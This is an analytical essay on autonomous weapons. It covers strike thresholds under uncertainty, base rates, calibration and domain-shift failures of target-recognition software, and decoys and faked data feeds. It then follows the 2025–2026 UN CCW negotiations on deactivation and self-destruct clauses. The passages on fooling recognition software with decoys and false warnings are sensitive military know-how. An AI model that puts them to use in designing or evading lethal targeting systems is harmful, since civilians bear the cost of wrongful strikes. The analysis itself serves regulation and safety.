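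If d rises above 0.99 in this example, referring is never worthwhile. This is the case for a missile two seconds from its target, because any delay means losing the target. It should strike if p is above 0.99 and otherwise turn away. A drone that can circle for an hour has a much lower d, so its designers have little excuse for leaving out the option to refer. But referring helps only if the operator adds something to the machine's judgment. An operator who tends to defer to the machine, as many people did in the experiments, may just confirm its best guess.

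If nobody replies, the weapon should hold fire, because a referral that lapses into an attack is only a veto with a time limit.

### Base rates

The probability p depends on the quality of the detector and on the base rate, which is the share of lawful targets among all the objects a weapon examines. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 95% of lawful targets and for 2% of everything else. The table shows the results when it examines 1,000 objects in two different places.

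| | 20 lawful targets | 500 lawful targets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 19 | 475 |
| False alarms | 19.6 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are wrong | 51% | 2% |

If a detector flags 95% of targets and 2% of harmless objects, the share of its alarms that are false depends on how rare targets are. On a road full of civilian traffic, with 20 targets and 980 harmless objects, it would raise about 19 correct alarms and 20 false ones. In the skies over Iraq in 2003, friendly objects outnumbered enemy ones by about 4,000 to 1. With the same error rates, nearly 99% of the detector's alarms there would have been false.

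A manufacturer that advertises "95% detection and 2% false alarms" has not told a commander how many strikes would be wrongful. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) directly measures the share of alarms that are wrong, called the false discovery rate. Even this figure applies only to the mix of objects in the test, because if there were no drones in the sky, every alarm would be wrong. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026), another drone detector, made 106,767 correct detections and 18,286 false ones, so about 15% of its alarms were wrong. It also missed about 12% of the drones.

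A stricter threshold reduces wrongful strikes but lets more lawful targets escape. The next table applies several thresholds to the hypothetical detector on the busy road, with 20 lawful targets and 980 other objects. It assumes that scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width and that the detector's designers correctly allowed for the base rate.

| Strike if p is at least | Lawful targets struck, out of 20 | Other objects struck, out of 980 |
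|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (the original setting) | 19.0 | 19.6 |
| 0.5 | 15.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 11.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 6.6 | 0.02 |

The original setting amounts to striking anything with at least a 4% chance of being a lawful target. With a threshold of 0.99, the weapon would make one wrongful strike in about 60 searches of this kind, but would pass over two-thirds of the lawful targets. Commanders would be tempted to relax such a rule, but they could do better by searching the place where half the objects are lawful targets. There, the same detector with the same threshold would strike about 73% of the lawful targets.

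### Repeated looks

A small risk per object can become a large risk over a whole mission. If a weapon has a 0.5% chance of wrongly passing an object as a target on each of 200 independent looks, the chance that it does so at least once is:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To keep the mission's risk to 1%, the risk per look would have to be about 1 in 20,000. Whoever sets the threshold therefore needs to estimate how many objects the weapon will examine. A drone that flies for nine hours needs a stricter setting than one that flies over the same road for ten minutes.

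Repeated looks at the same object are often not independent. If the software mistakes a van for a rocket launcher because of the pipes on its roof, it will probably make the same mistake in the next 50 video frames. The mission risk is lower than the formula gives, because 50 frames of one van are closer to one look than to 50. But for the same reason, requiring three matching frames before a strike gives less protection than it seems to. A different sensor or a view from the other side of the van would be a better check.

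Copies of the software can also all make the same mistake, whereas a hundred soldiers would probably not all misjudge the same van. Devitt (2020), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, expects people to demand far more competence from an autonomous weapon than from a soldier, because one fault could recur in hundreds or thousands of weapons.

### Why stated confidence misleads

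The formulas above use the true probability that an object is a lawful target. A weapon's software produces a confidence score, which may be very different from that probability. Calibration is the agreement between the two. If software is well calibrated, about 95% of identifications with a score of 0.95 are correct.

*Selective Monocular Precession Estimation under Geometric and Evaluation Ambiguity* (2026), a study of spacecraft vision, treats calibration as something researchers must demonstrate. Its system can withhold an answer, but its reports leave the field for calibrated confidence empty because the researchers had no untouched data to check it against. Weapon designers should be at least as cautious about claiming calibrated confidence.

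Scores can mislead because of how the software calculates them. Many image-recognition networks give each class a raw score, then use a formula called softmax to convert these into shares that add up to 1. Suppose the only classes are tank, armoured carrier and rocket launcher. A real tank gets raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, which softmax converts into 94% for "tank". A tractor fits all three classes badly and gets −1, −4 and −5, but it also comes out as 94% tank, because softmax uses only the differences between the raw scores. The 94% means only that the tractor looks more like a tank than like a carrier or launcher, so a high score doesn't rule out that the object is none of the three.

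*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) reports this problem in pictures of birds. One classifier wrongly accepted 16.3% of birds from species outside its list as a listed species. Among the unfamiliar birds it classified with a confidence of at least 0.9, it wrongly accepted 44.2%. Telling bird species apart is in some ways harder than telling tanks from buses, but military vehicles and civilian trucks can also look alike, and some share a chassis.

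Engineers can correct some overconfidence after training. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a number chosen on separate test data. Dividing by 2 would lower the confidence for both the tank and the tractor from 94% to 74%. This may make confidence more realistic on average, but it doesn't help the software tell the two vehicles apart.

Well-calibrated scores can also become inaccurate when the base rate changes. Suppose a score of 0.95 was accurate in a trial where half the vehicles were lawful targets. On the busy road, where only 2% are, the same score would mean a 28% chance that the vehicle is a lawful target. A score of 0.99 would mean a 67% chance. A 99% chance would require a score of about 0.9998, and few trials are large enough to check whether such a score is accurate.

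Changes in the surroundings can reduce accuracy even more. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested software that recognises vehicles in images from synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and in bad weather. A network trained on images of 40 civilian vehicle models in two simple scenes correctly identified 96.8% of the vehicles in other images of those scenes, but only 22.8% in three new, more cluttered scenes.

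This was partly because the network had learned to recognise the ground. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles in a separate test with familiar scenes, the network still identified the vehicle model correctly 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. In the new scenes, it was more accurate when it was shown only the vehicle (30.8%) than when it was shown the whole picture. A threshold based on trials at one test range could therefore be almost meaningless in another country. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) likewise warns that targeting models can misidentify civilian vehicles in unfamiliar terrain.

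Shaya also trained networks without images of some vehicles from the test angle. When the nearest training images of those vehicles were 45 degrees away, the networks identified 9.0% of them correctly and labelled 89.5% as one of the vehicles they had seen from the test angle. Shaya calls these confident misidentifications. But the networks had to name a vehicle every time, and Shaya reports no confidence scores, so the results don't show how many of these errors a confidence threshold would have caught.

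His suggested remedy uses the radar's viewing angle instead of the software's confidence. The angle is always available, so the software can compare it with the angles in its library and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is too large. Accuracy fell by 15 to 20 percentage points for every 15 degrees of gap, and designers could use that rate to set the limit. A weapon could apply similar tests to the weather or the type of terrain. Such tests would catch some cases in which the software is wrong but has a high confidence score.

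Decoys can defeat both approaches. An inflatable tank with the right shape and a heater inside may match the target profile as well as a real tank does, in familiar terrain and from a familiar angle, so a doubt threshold would not prevent the strike. The attacker loses a missile if the decoy is in an empty field, but people may die if it is beside an occupied house.

### Experiments with software that can decline

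Evaluating software that can decline to answer requires measuring both how often it answers and how often its answers are right. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) calls the share of cases the software answers "coverage". Software that answers only one case in 100 may be very accurate on those cases and still be nearly useless.

The most relevant recent test is in *JointHRRP-Net* (2026), which describes software that recognises targets from radar echoes under several kinds of jamming at once. In a test that included unfamiliar targets, the software accepted 99.75% of the familiar ones, or all but one in 400, and identified 96.29% of them correctly.

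The software was less impressive at separating familiar from unfamiliar targets. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar target scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, was 90.53%. If the software used the same scores to accept or refuse targets, it must have accepted at least 9% of the unfamiliar ones, because every target it refused scored below 99.75% of the familiar ones. The true share could be much higher. It would be about 83% if the two groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width. For a weapon, unfamiliar objects are the most likely to include civilian vehicles, so the refusal rate for familiar targets is a poor measure of safety.

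In a separate test without unfamiliar targets, accuracy fell as noise and jamming worsened, to about 76% in the worst combination. A weapon that refused to attack in such conditions would be safer, but the enemy could then protect its vehicles with a jammer.

Conformal prediction is a more formal way to decline, in which the software gives a set of plausible answers instead of one. It first measures how poorly its predictions match the correct labels in a separate batch of images. It then uses those measurements to choose a cutoff for including answers, so that on average the sets contain the right one a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2025) tested the method on frames from drone videos showing seven kinds of event, such as floods, fires and traffic collisions.

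A weapon could be programmed to attack only if every label in the set was a lawful target. The set "tank or armoured carrier" would permit an attack, but "tank or tractor" would not. An empty set, which the simplest version of the method can produce, should also stop the attack. Pourkamali-Anaraki found that the method gave useful estimates of uncertainty even with few labelled images, and that temperature scaling did not consistently make the sets smaller.

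The 90% guarantee is an average over all images, so the software could do very well on tanks and badly on ambulances. It also does not mean that 90% of the sets with a single label are right. Most importantly, it assumes that the images the software sees in use resemble the labelled ones. In war, that assumption fails as soon as the terrain changes or the enemy starts disguising its vehicles.

*Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested detectors that search aerial images for whatever objects a user names. Grounding DINO raised only 160 false alarms but missed too many objects to be practical. With OWLv2, about 69% of alarms were false. According to the study, this may suit search and rescue, where people can filter out the false alarms. If a weapon attacked on every alarm, nobody would filter out the false ones first.

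*HOpenCls* (2025) found similar extremes in images used to map crops and land, where some methods labelled too few objects as unknown and others too many. *Beyond Confidence* (2025) found that how often vehicle software declined to answer varied with the sensor and the surroundings. Each combination of weapon, sensor and terrain would therefore need its own trials. No public test of a fielded weapon appears to give both its refusal rate for lawful targets and its error rate for civilian objects.

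### An enemy that creates doubt

If a weapon holds fire when identification is uncertain, the enemy has a reason to create uncertainty. Soldiers can throw farm netting over a launcher or park it among lorries. They can also falsify data. Devitt describes a crew about to fire on a building when a data feed shows civilians walking past. The enemy has faked the feed, but by coincidence there really are civilians outside.

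Camouflage has always protected soldiers in this way, and a vehicle can still be attacked after one weapon withholds fire. The weapon can circle for another look, or pass the decision to a person or to a drone with a different sensor. The objection is much stronger for a missile with no time for another look and no communications link, because the target usually escapes if the missile withholds its attack.

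If the enemy disguises 15 of the 20 targets on the busy road so well that the detector misses them all, the detector will find about 4.8 of the other five and still raise 19.6 false alarms. About 80% of its alarms will then be wrong, up from 51%. Lowering the threshold would be a poor response, because although it might catch some disguised vehicles, it would also flag more of the civilian vehicles they imitate.

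The original formula also applies to suspicious warnings. If a wrongful strike is 99 times as bad as a missed target, the crew should hold fire when warned about civilians unless the warning is at least 99% likely to be false. An enemy could exploit this by repeatedly sending false warnings. The remedy is to secure the feed or find a second source, because if the crew gets used to ignoring warnings, it will eventually ignore a true one.

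Musandu raises the opposite danger of an "induced" attack, in which deception or tampering makes a weapon fire when it should not. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists resistance to jamming and deliberate interference among the requirements for radar recognition. Trials should therefore include people who try to fool the software, both into firing when it should not and into withholding fire when it should not.

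### Commanders who lower the threshold

A commander under pressure can defeat this safeguard by lowering the certainty threshold from 0.99 to 0.6. The governor's designers partly anticipated this by requiring special two-key permission for any change to the prohibitions that represent the law of war. But they describe the certainty thresholds as settings for a particular mission, which suggests that these would be easier to change. On the busy road, lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.5 would raise the expected number of wrongful strikes about a hundredfold, even with every prohibition unchanged.

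The governor also allows operators to override some constraints. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) discusses the consequences of such overrides and describes a "responsibility advisor" to accompany them. Arkin told Hyman that a message would go to military lawyers for review afterwards, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from attacking illegally. Review could work if the army punishes misconduct, but it would do little if the army's leaders wanted the lower threshold.

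It would be stronger for the manufacturer or defence ministry to lock in a minimum confidence level for firing, which commanders could raise but nobody in the field could go below. The weapon could also record the setting for each mission, so that investigators could tell a recognition error from a decision to accept more errors. A government could still order new software to get around these measures, but it would have to do so deliberately and leave a trace.

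There is also a case for letting the threshold vary, since the rocket launcher about to fire on a town justified a lower one than an ordinary truck did. If the minimum is too rigid, a commander may switch to an unguided weapon that has no threshold. Approving several settings in advance, each for a specified kind of target and place, would be better than letting a commander enter any number.

### Who sets the number

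A threshold of 0.99 follows from a judgment that one wrongful strike is as bad as 99 missed targets, a ratio that no laboratory can measure. Using a single ratio also ignores differences between wrongful strikes, since hitting an empty lorry and hitting a school bus would both count as W. Some people would refuse to put such harms on a common scale. If they treated a wrongful strike as infinitely bad, the threshold would be 1 and the weapon could never fire.

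The best argument for specifying numerically how certain a weapon must be before it fires is that soldiers already risk hitting the wrong target whenever they fire without being certain. Others can examine a written number, and testers can check whether the weapon keeps to it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes a related number used in American military practice, the Non-combatant Casualty Value, which sets a threshold for acceptable civilian harm. But a number hidden in classified software is no more open to challenge than a soldier's private judgment, and it can look more objective than it is.

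Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that a legitimate forum with many kinds of participant should deliberate and set limits on acceptable risk. They would consider how likely and how severe the harm is, how much risk the community is willing to accept, and how good the evidence for the estimates is. They admit that the relevant community is hard to define for an international rule. This is a serious difficulty, because the people most at risk from a wrongful strike are often civilians on the other side, and an army that sets its own threshold need not consult them.

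An international forum could agree on minimum probabilities of correct identification for broad categories, such as warships at sea or vehicles in towns, though not for every road. Governments could set stricter national limits, and commanders could raise them further for a particular mission. Engineers would then have to work out which confidence score corresponds to the required probability in the place where the weapon will be used. If nobody has tested the software in similar terrain, with a similar share of civilian objects, they have no sound way to do this, and the weapon should either refer every target to a person or not be launched.

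## The United Nations text of 2026: deactivation and self-destruction

For more than a century, governments have required some weapons to make themselves harmless. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines covers contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Unanchored ones must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them, and anchored ones must do so as soon as they break loose. The convention also forbids torpedoes that remain dangerous after missing their target.

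The rule on unanchored mines is in effect an early rule for link loss, because it lets a mine stay dangerous for at most an hour after the crew loses control of it. A mine drifting at 2 knots would cover about 3.7 kilometres in that hour, so a navy could still work out which waters to warn ships about.

Amended Protocol II of 1996 to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) contains newer standards. The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties, and its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The technical annex to the amended protocol covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance, and hand-laid ones outside marked areas. No more than 10% of these mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, and with both mechanisms no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work as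 a mine after 120 days.

If an army scattered 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could fail to self-destruct in the first month, and up to 10 could still be working after 120 days. If 1,000 did fail, the backup would have to disable 99% of them. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires similar mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and gives no figures.

All these rules depend on simple physical events, such as a set time passing, a mooring breaking or a torpedo missing, and not on doubt about the target. The mine standard shortens the period in which a mine can kill civilians, which saves lives after the fighting has moved on, but it does not protect civilians who step on the mine during that period.

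The United States and Russia are both parties to the amended protocol, so both have already accepted binding time limits within which some weapons must disable themselves, though these limits do not cover weapons that search for targets.

### The clause of December 2025

In 2023 the CCW's parties told a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". That phrase let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same text as governments that did not. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of automatic transcripts, records the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, reading out the mandate at the last session.

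In den Bosch revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a version from November 2024 and several from 2025. Under the version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization.

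The provision's wording leaves much open. "Should" is weaker than the verbs used elsewhere in the draft, which says that states "must" ensure individual accountability and "shall" refrain from making weapons that cannot be used lawfully.

"Can be deactivated" describes an ability, so an operator who ignores a working off switch would not breach the clause, though they might breach the treaty duty to cancel a mistaken attack. The clause does not specify who must have the switch. Like the American directive, it does not specify how long the switch must keep working, so a drone would arguably comply if its operator could switch it off while it circled but not once it had begun to dive.

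The text gives no figure for "timely". The natural meaning is soon enough to prevent the harm, but a government could also read it as soon enough to prevent the next attack, which would be useless for a drone that can attack only once. A command that takes a minute to arrive might be timely for a weapon with nine hours of flight left, but far too late for the same weapon in its final approach.

The clause does not define its three built-in mechanisms, but the diplomats may have had in mind the definitions in the amended Protocol II. Under that protocol, self-destruction means that an automatic mechanism destroys the munition, and self-neutralization means that an automatic mechanism makes it inoperable. Self-deactivation means that an essential component, such as a battery, runs out permanently. If that last definition applied to drones, a manufacturer could argue that a drone with a single-use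 battery already complies, even though its warhead might still be dangerous to anyone who finds it.

Unlike the mine protocol, the clause sets no deadline and no failure rate. Copying the protocol's figures would not help. A 30-day limit suits a weapon that stays in place until a target arrives, but a Switchblade flies for about 15 minutes, so its limit would have to be in minutes. The one-hour limit set in 1907 is closer to a suitable limit for a loitering munition.

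The most important words are "and/or". The table shows how much depends on them for four hypothetical weapons.

| Weapon | Complies if both safeguards are necessary | Complies if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with a radio link and a self-destruct timer | Yes | Yes |
| Drone with a radio link only | No | Yes |
| Drone with a self-destruct timer only | No | Yes |
| Missile with neither | No | No |

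"And/or" allows the more lenient reading. An army could field a drone that nobody can stop after launch, provided that it eventually destroys itself, or one that can be stopped only through a radio link. The ICRC's position is stricter, since it accepts built-in mechanisms instead of human deactivation only where designers cannot provide human deactivation.

The draft has no provision for measuring a weapon's uncertainty about a target, setting a minimum confidence level or making the weapon hold fire below that level. A weapon could therefore comply with every measure on the list and still attack an object that its software has identified with a confidence score of 0.4. Related provisions prohibit use where nobody can anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as the law requires, and direct states to reduce automation bias. The general requirement to follow international humanitarian law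 (IHL) also includes the presumption of civilian status, at least for states that accept that rule.

### Which weapons the text covers

The clause applies only to weapons that meet the text's description of a lethal autonomous weapon. In December, the text described such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The description remained in dispute until the last evening of the talks, when the chair put his understanding of the final wording on record. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026, a system's capabilities determine whether it fits the description, whatever its designers intended. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose or primary function.

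The maker of a drone that can choose its own targets therefore cannot escape the rules by calling it a reconnaissance drone with an optional attack mode.

The chair also distinguished a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that the attackers themselves have identified, from a category within which the system chooses. A weapon that chooses within a category still fits the description, which implies that one aimed at a group people have picked out may not. A Brimstone searching a defined area for any armoured vehicle would then be covered. A Ukrainian drone with target lock, following the one truck its operator marked, probably would not be, so the clause on deactivation would not apply to it even if it lost its link a minute before impact.

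Some cases will fall in between and be hard to classify, such as when a commander identifies a column of 20 vehicles and launches a drone whose software picks which one to attack. Under the chair's explanation, the column seems to count as a specific group, but that becomes doubtful if it splits up among civilian traffic.

### Care or capacity

By July 2026 the measures for human control were in paragraph 36 of the draft final report. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement Bonnie Docherty delivered on 1 September, listed the parts of the paragraph states should keep, including the ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) likewise called the paragraph's four measures essential and warned against making them less detailed.

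Both organisations wanted the rules to go further and prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC also wanted to limit the remaining weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would partly reduce the need for a doubt threshold, because such objects rarely lose their military character between launch and strike. The December draft had included a restriction to military objects, but it was gone by July.

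On 1 September the delegates argued over whether a person must keep the power to act after launching a weapon. Ireland had proposed that people "retain the capacity to give effect" to their judgment throughout the system's operation. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Singapore objected that this seemed to demand constant human control, which would contradict autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully.

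Norway answered that the proposal meant only that, if the law requires a person to make a judgment at some point, the person must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. This reading deals with Singapore's example fairly well, because there is usually no new judgment to make during a five-second flight, though there may be many during a five-hour one. But this reading still assumes that the law requires reassessment during the flight, and lawyers disagree about whether Additional Protocol I does.

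The United States has rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, the US Military Academy's centre for the law of war. American representatives argued that existing law does not require a fixed standard of control, and that such a standard could unnecessarily restrict legitimate weapons.

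Pakistan's delegate objected that care is a standard of conduct, while capacity is an ability to act. If care is enough, a commander who acted diligently has met the obligation, whatever the weapon could do. The commander in the earlier ceasefire example may have planned the launch with great care and still had no way to recall the drone when the war stopped. The American wording may be adequate for a missile that arrives within seconds, but Pakistan's argument is better when the weapon flies for hours.

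Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures, including deactivation, were requirements. Israel saw them as practical tools that might help in some circumstances, and wanted the list to be introduced with the words "can include, where appropriate." Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations either. Bangladesh warned that permissive wording would turn essential safeguards into options. The ICRC said that all the measures were necessary, though their details would vary.

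The ICRC added that the measures were already modest, noting that two of them required only that a user "can" do something. If the measures were still lettered as in the December draft, one of the two was the clause on deactivation. The ICRC was right on this point, because a duty to install an off switch does not oblige anyone to abandon a lawful attack.

Norway praised the chair's opening sentence for leaving open whether the measures were mandatory or optional. This may have been the only way to reach consensus among 128 governments, but it is little help to an engineer who has to know whether to fit the receiver.

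### Türkiye's statement

On 4 September, shortly before the group adopted its report, Türkiye stated for the record that the text's references to control and human judgment created no new legal standards and did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and said that "must" in the text reflected only each state's existing obligations.

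The part about constant control is less controversial than it sounds. Norway's own proposal stated that it did not imply constant direct human control, and the ICRC had told delegates that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects, which does not always mean controlling the weapon itself. A timer can satisfy the December clause, so the clause is also compatible with Türkiye's interpretation.

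Türkiye differed more sharply from the others over what should happen next, opposing the treatment of the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. If its view prevailed, governments could still cite the clause on deactivation as good practice, but nobody could enforce it.

### Whether the clause survived

The experts finished in the early hours of 5 September, but the report is officially dated the 4th because they had agreed to stop the clock. The UN's disarmament office lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). The drafts and statements in the table suggest that the clause on deactivation survived, but the transcripts and the campaigners' accounts do not quote it, so neither its inclusion nor its adopted wording is confirmed.

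| Date | Stage | What is known about the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | Rolling text | Fourth measure on the list, (d) |
| 7 July 2026 | Draft final report | In paragraph 36, as an ability to deactivate or neutralize |
| 1 September | Debate on the chair's August suggestions | The measures are in paragraph 38, and (d) contains the word "can" |
| 3 September | Revised draft report | The measures are in paragraph 37, and the chair splits one of them in two |
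| 4 September | Text shortly before adoption | The measures are in paragraph 36, and (d) now concerns mission parameters |

The clause on deactivation, formerly at (d), may still be in the draft, even though the last row suggests that it was removed. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair said when he presented the revised draft that he had split one measure into two and kept its content. If he split one of the first two measures, the measure on mission parameters would have moved from (c) to (d), and the clause on deactivation from (d) to (e).

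Two other facts support the same conclusion. The chair announced that he had deleted a different paragraph that morning, but did not mention any deletion of this clause. After the session, Human Rights Watch listed what the final report had lost. The list did not include deactivation, although the organisation had asked states to keep it only days before.

The clause therefore probably survived in some form, but this is not certain. The negotiators continued in private on the last two evenings, and the paragraph numbers changed again between 3 and 4 September, which suggests that they removed or merged another paragraph. They could also have changed "timely" or "and/or" without anyone mentioning it in public. A government or company relying on the clause should check the report itself.

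### Cuts in the last days

On 3 September, the chair deleted the paragraph on weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring them, with exceptions for training and countermeasures. The chair explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", because it is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but were willing to continue. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum basis for moving forward.

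Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted version also no longer refers to the design and development of autonomous weapons, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The organisation also says that the text now covers only IHL instead of all international law. This narrowing may be smaller than it appears, because In den Bosch later summarised the agreed requirement as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", and Norway had interpreted a similar American phrase as including human rights law where that applies in war.

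Removing the requirement of predictability and reliability matters most for attacks on doubtful targets. According to the ICRC, the July draft would have required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. This requirement set no doubt threshold, but a government that had to show that its weapon identified targets reliably would have had to test how often the weapon was wrong, and might then have had to measure the weapon's uncertainty. Without it, the text is further from any rule on self-interruption than it was in July.

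Some delegations had practical objections to the terms "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable". According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September, Britain said that none of them had a distinct legal meaning. It preferred to keep explainability and drop traceability, which engineers use to mean the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output. Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately", since no weapon is perfectly predictable. Ukraine, which was using such technology in a war, supported keeping predictability and reliability, arguing that any responsible user would want them. These were arguments for better wording, and most did not require deleting the terms.

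Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text. Austria complained more discreetly the following week that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Pressure also came from Israel, which, according to the transcript of 1 September, had asked to remove the reference to ethical considerations and to limit the paragraph on lawful use to IHL.

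Russia's position was consistent with a weaker text. According to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate told a preparatory meeting that IHL already applies fully to these weapons and that he saw no convincing case for extra restrictions. He also argued that the weapons could reduce harm in war. Russia accepted that human control was important, but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods. Under that approach, one army could fit every drone with an abort channel while another fitted only a timer, and both could claim to exercise control.

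Austria drew the opposite conclusion from the same talks. It said that humans must always remain in control, and warned that differing national interpretations could undermine international law. It argued that, after ten years of discussion, another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the issues the experts had failed to settle in their last week.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

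The experts' report recommended that the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work would continue. The second recommendation mattered more, because it left every government able to block a mandate to negotiate.

Before the conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots coalition called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol, in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). By September, 76 states favoured negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, about 55% of its members. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument, but in Geneva a majority was not enough to adopt a mandate.

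The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group of experts received two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The participants agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. RTS reported that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules.

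Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

Both reactions are reasonable. The mandate has moved from formulating elements to developing an instrument, which is progress for a body that had discussed the subject for more than a decade. But the new wording did not change any government's position on binding rules.

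The experts could use the two years to work on the clause on deactivation, whatever its legal status. They could require any weapon that flies long enough for circumstances to change to have both a built-in mechanism and a way for people to deactivate it. They could also set deadlines and failure rates for each type of weapon, as the mine protocol did, and add a duty to hold fire when identification is too uncertain. Even a voluntary standard with figures would give buyers and testers something to check. Making it binding on every party would require a protocol. The United States or Russia could block one in the CCW, or let it pass and decline to join.
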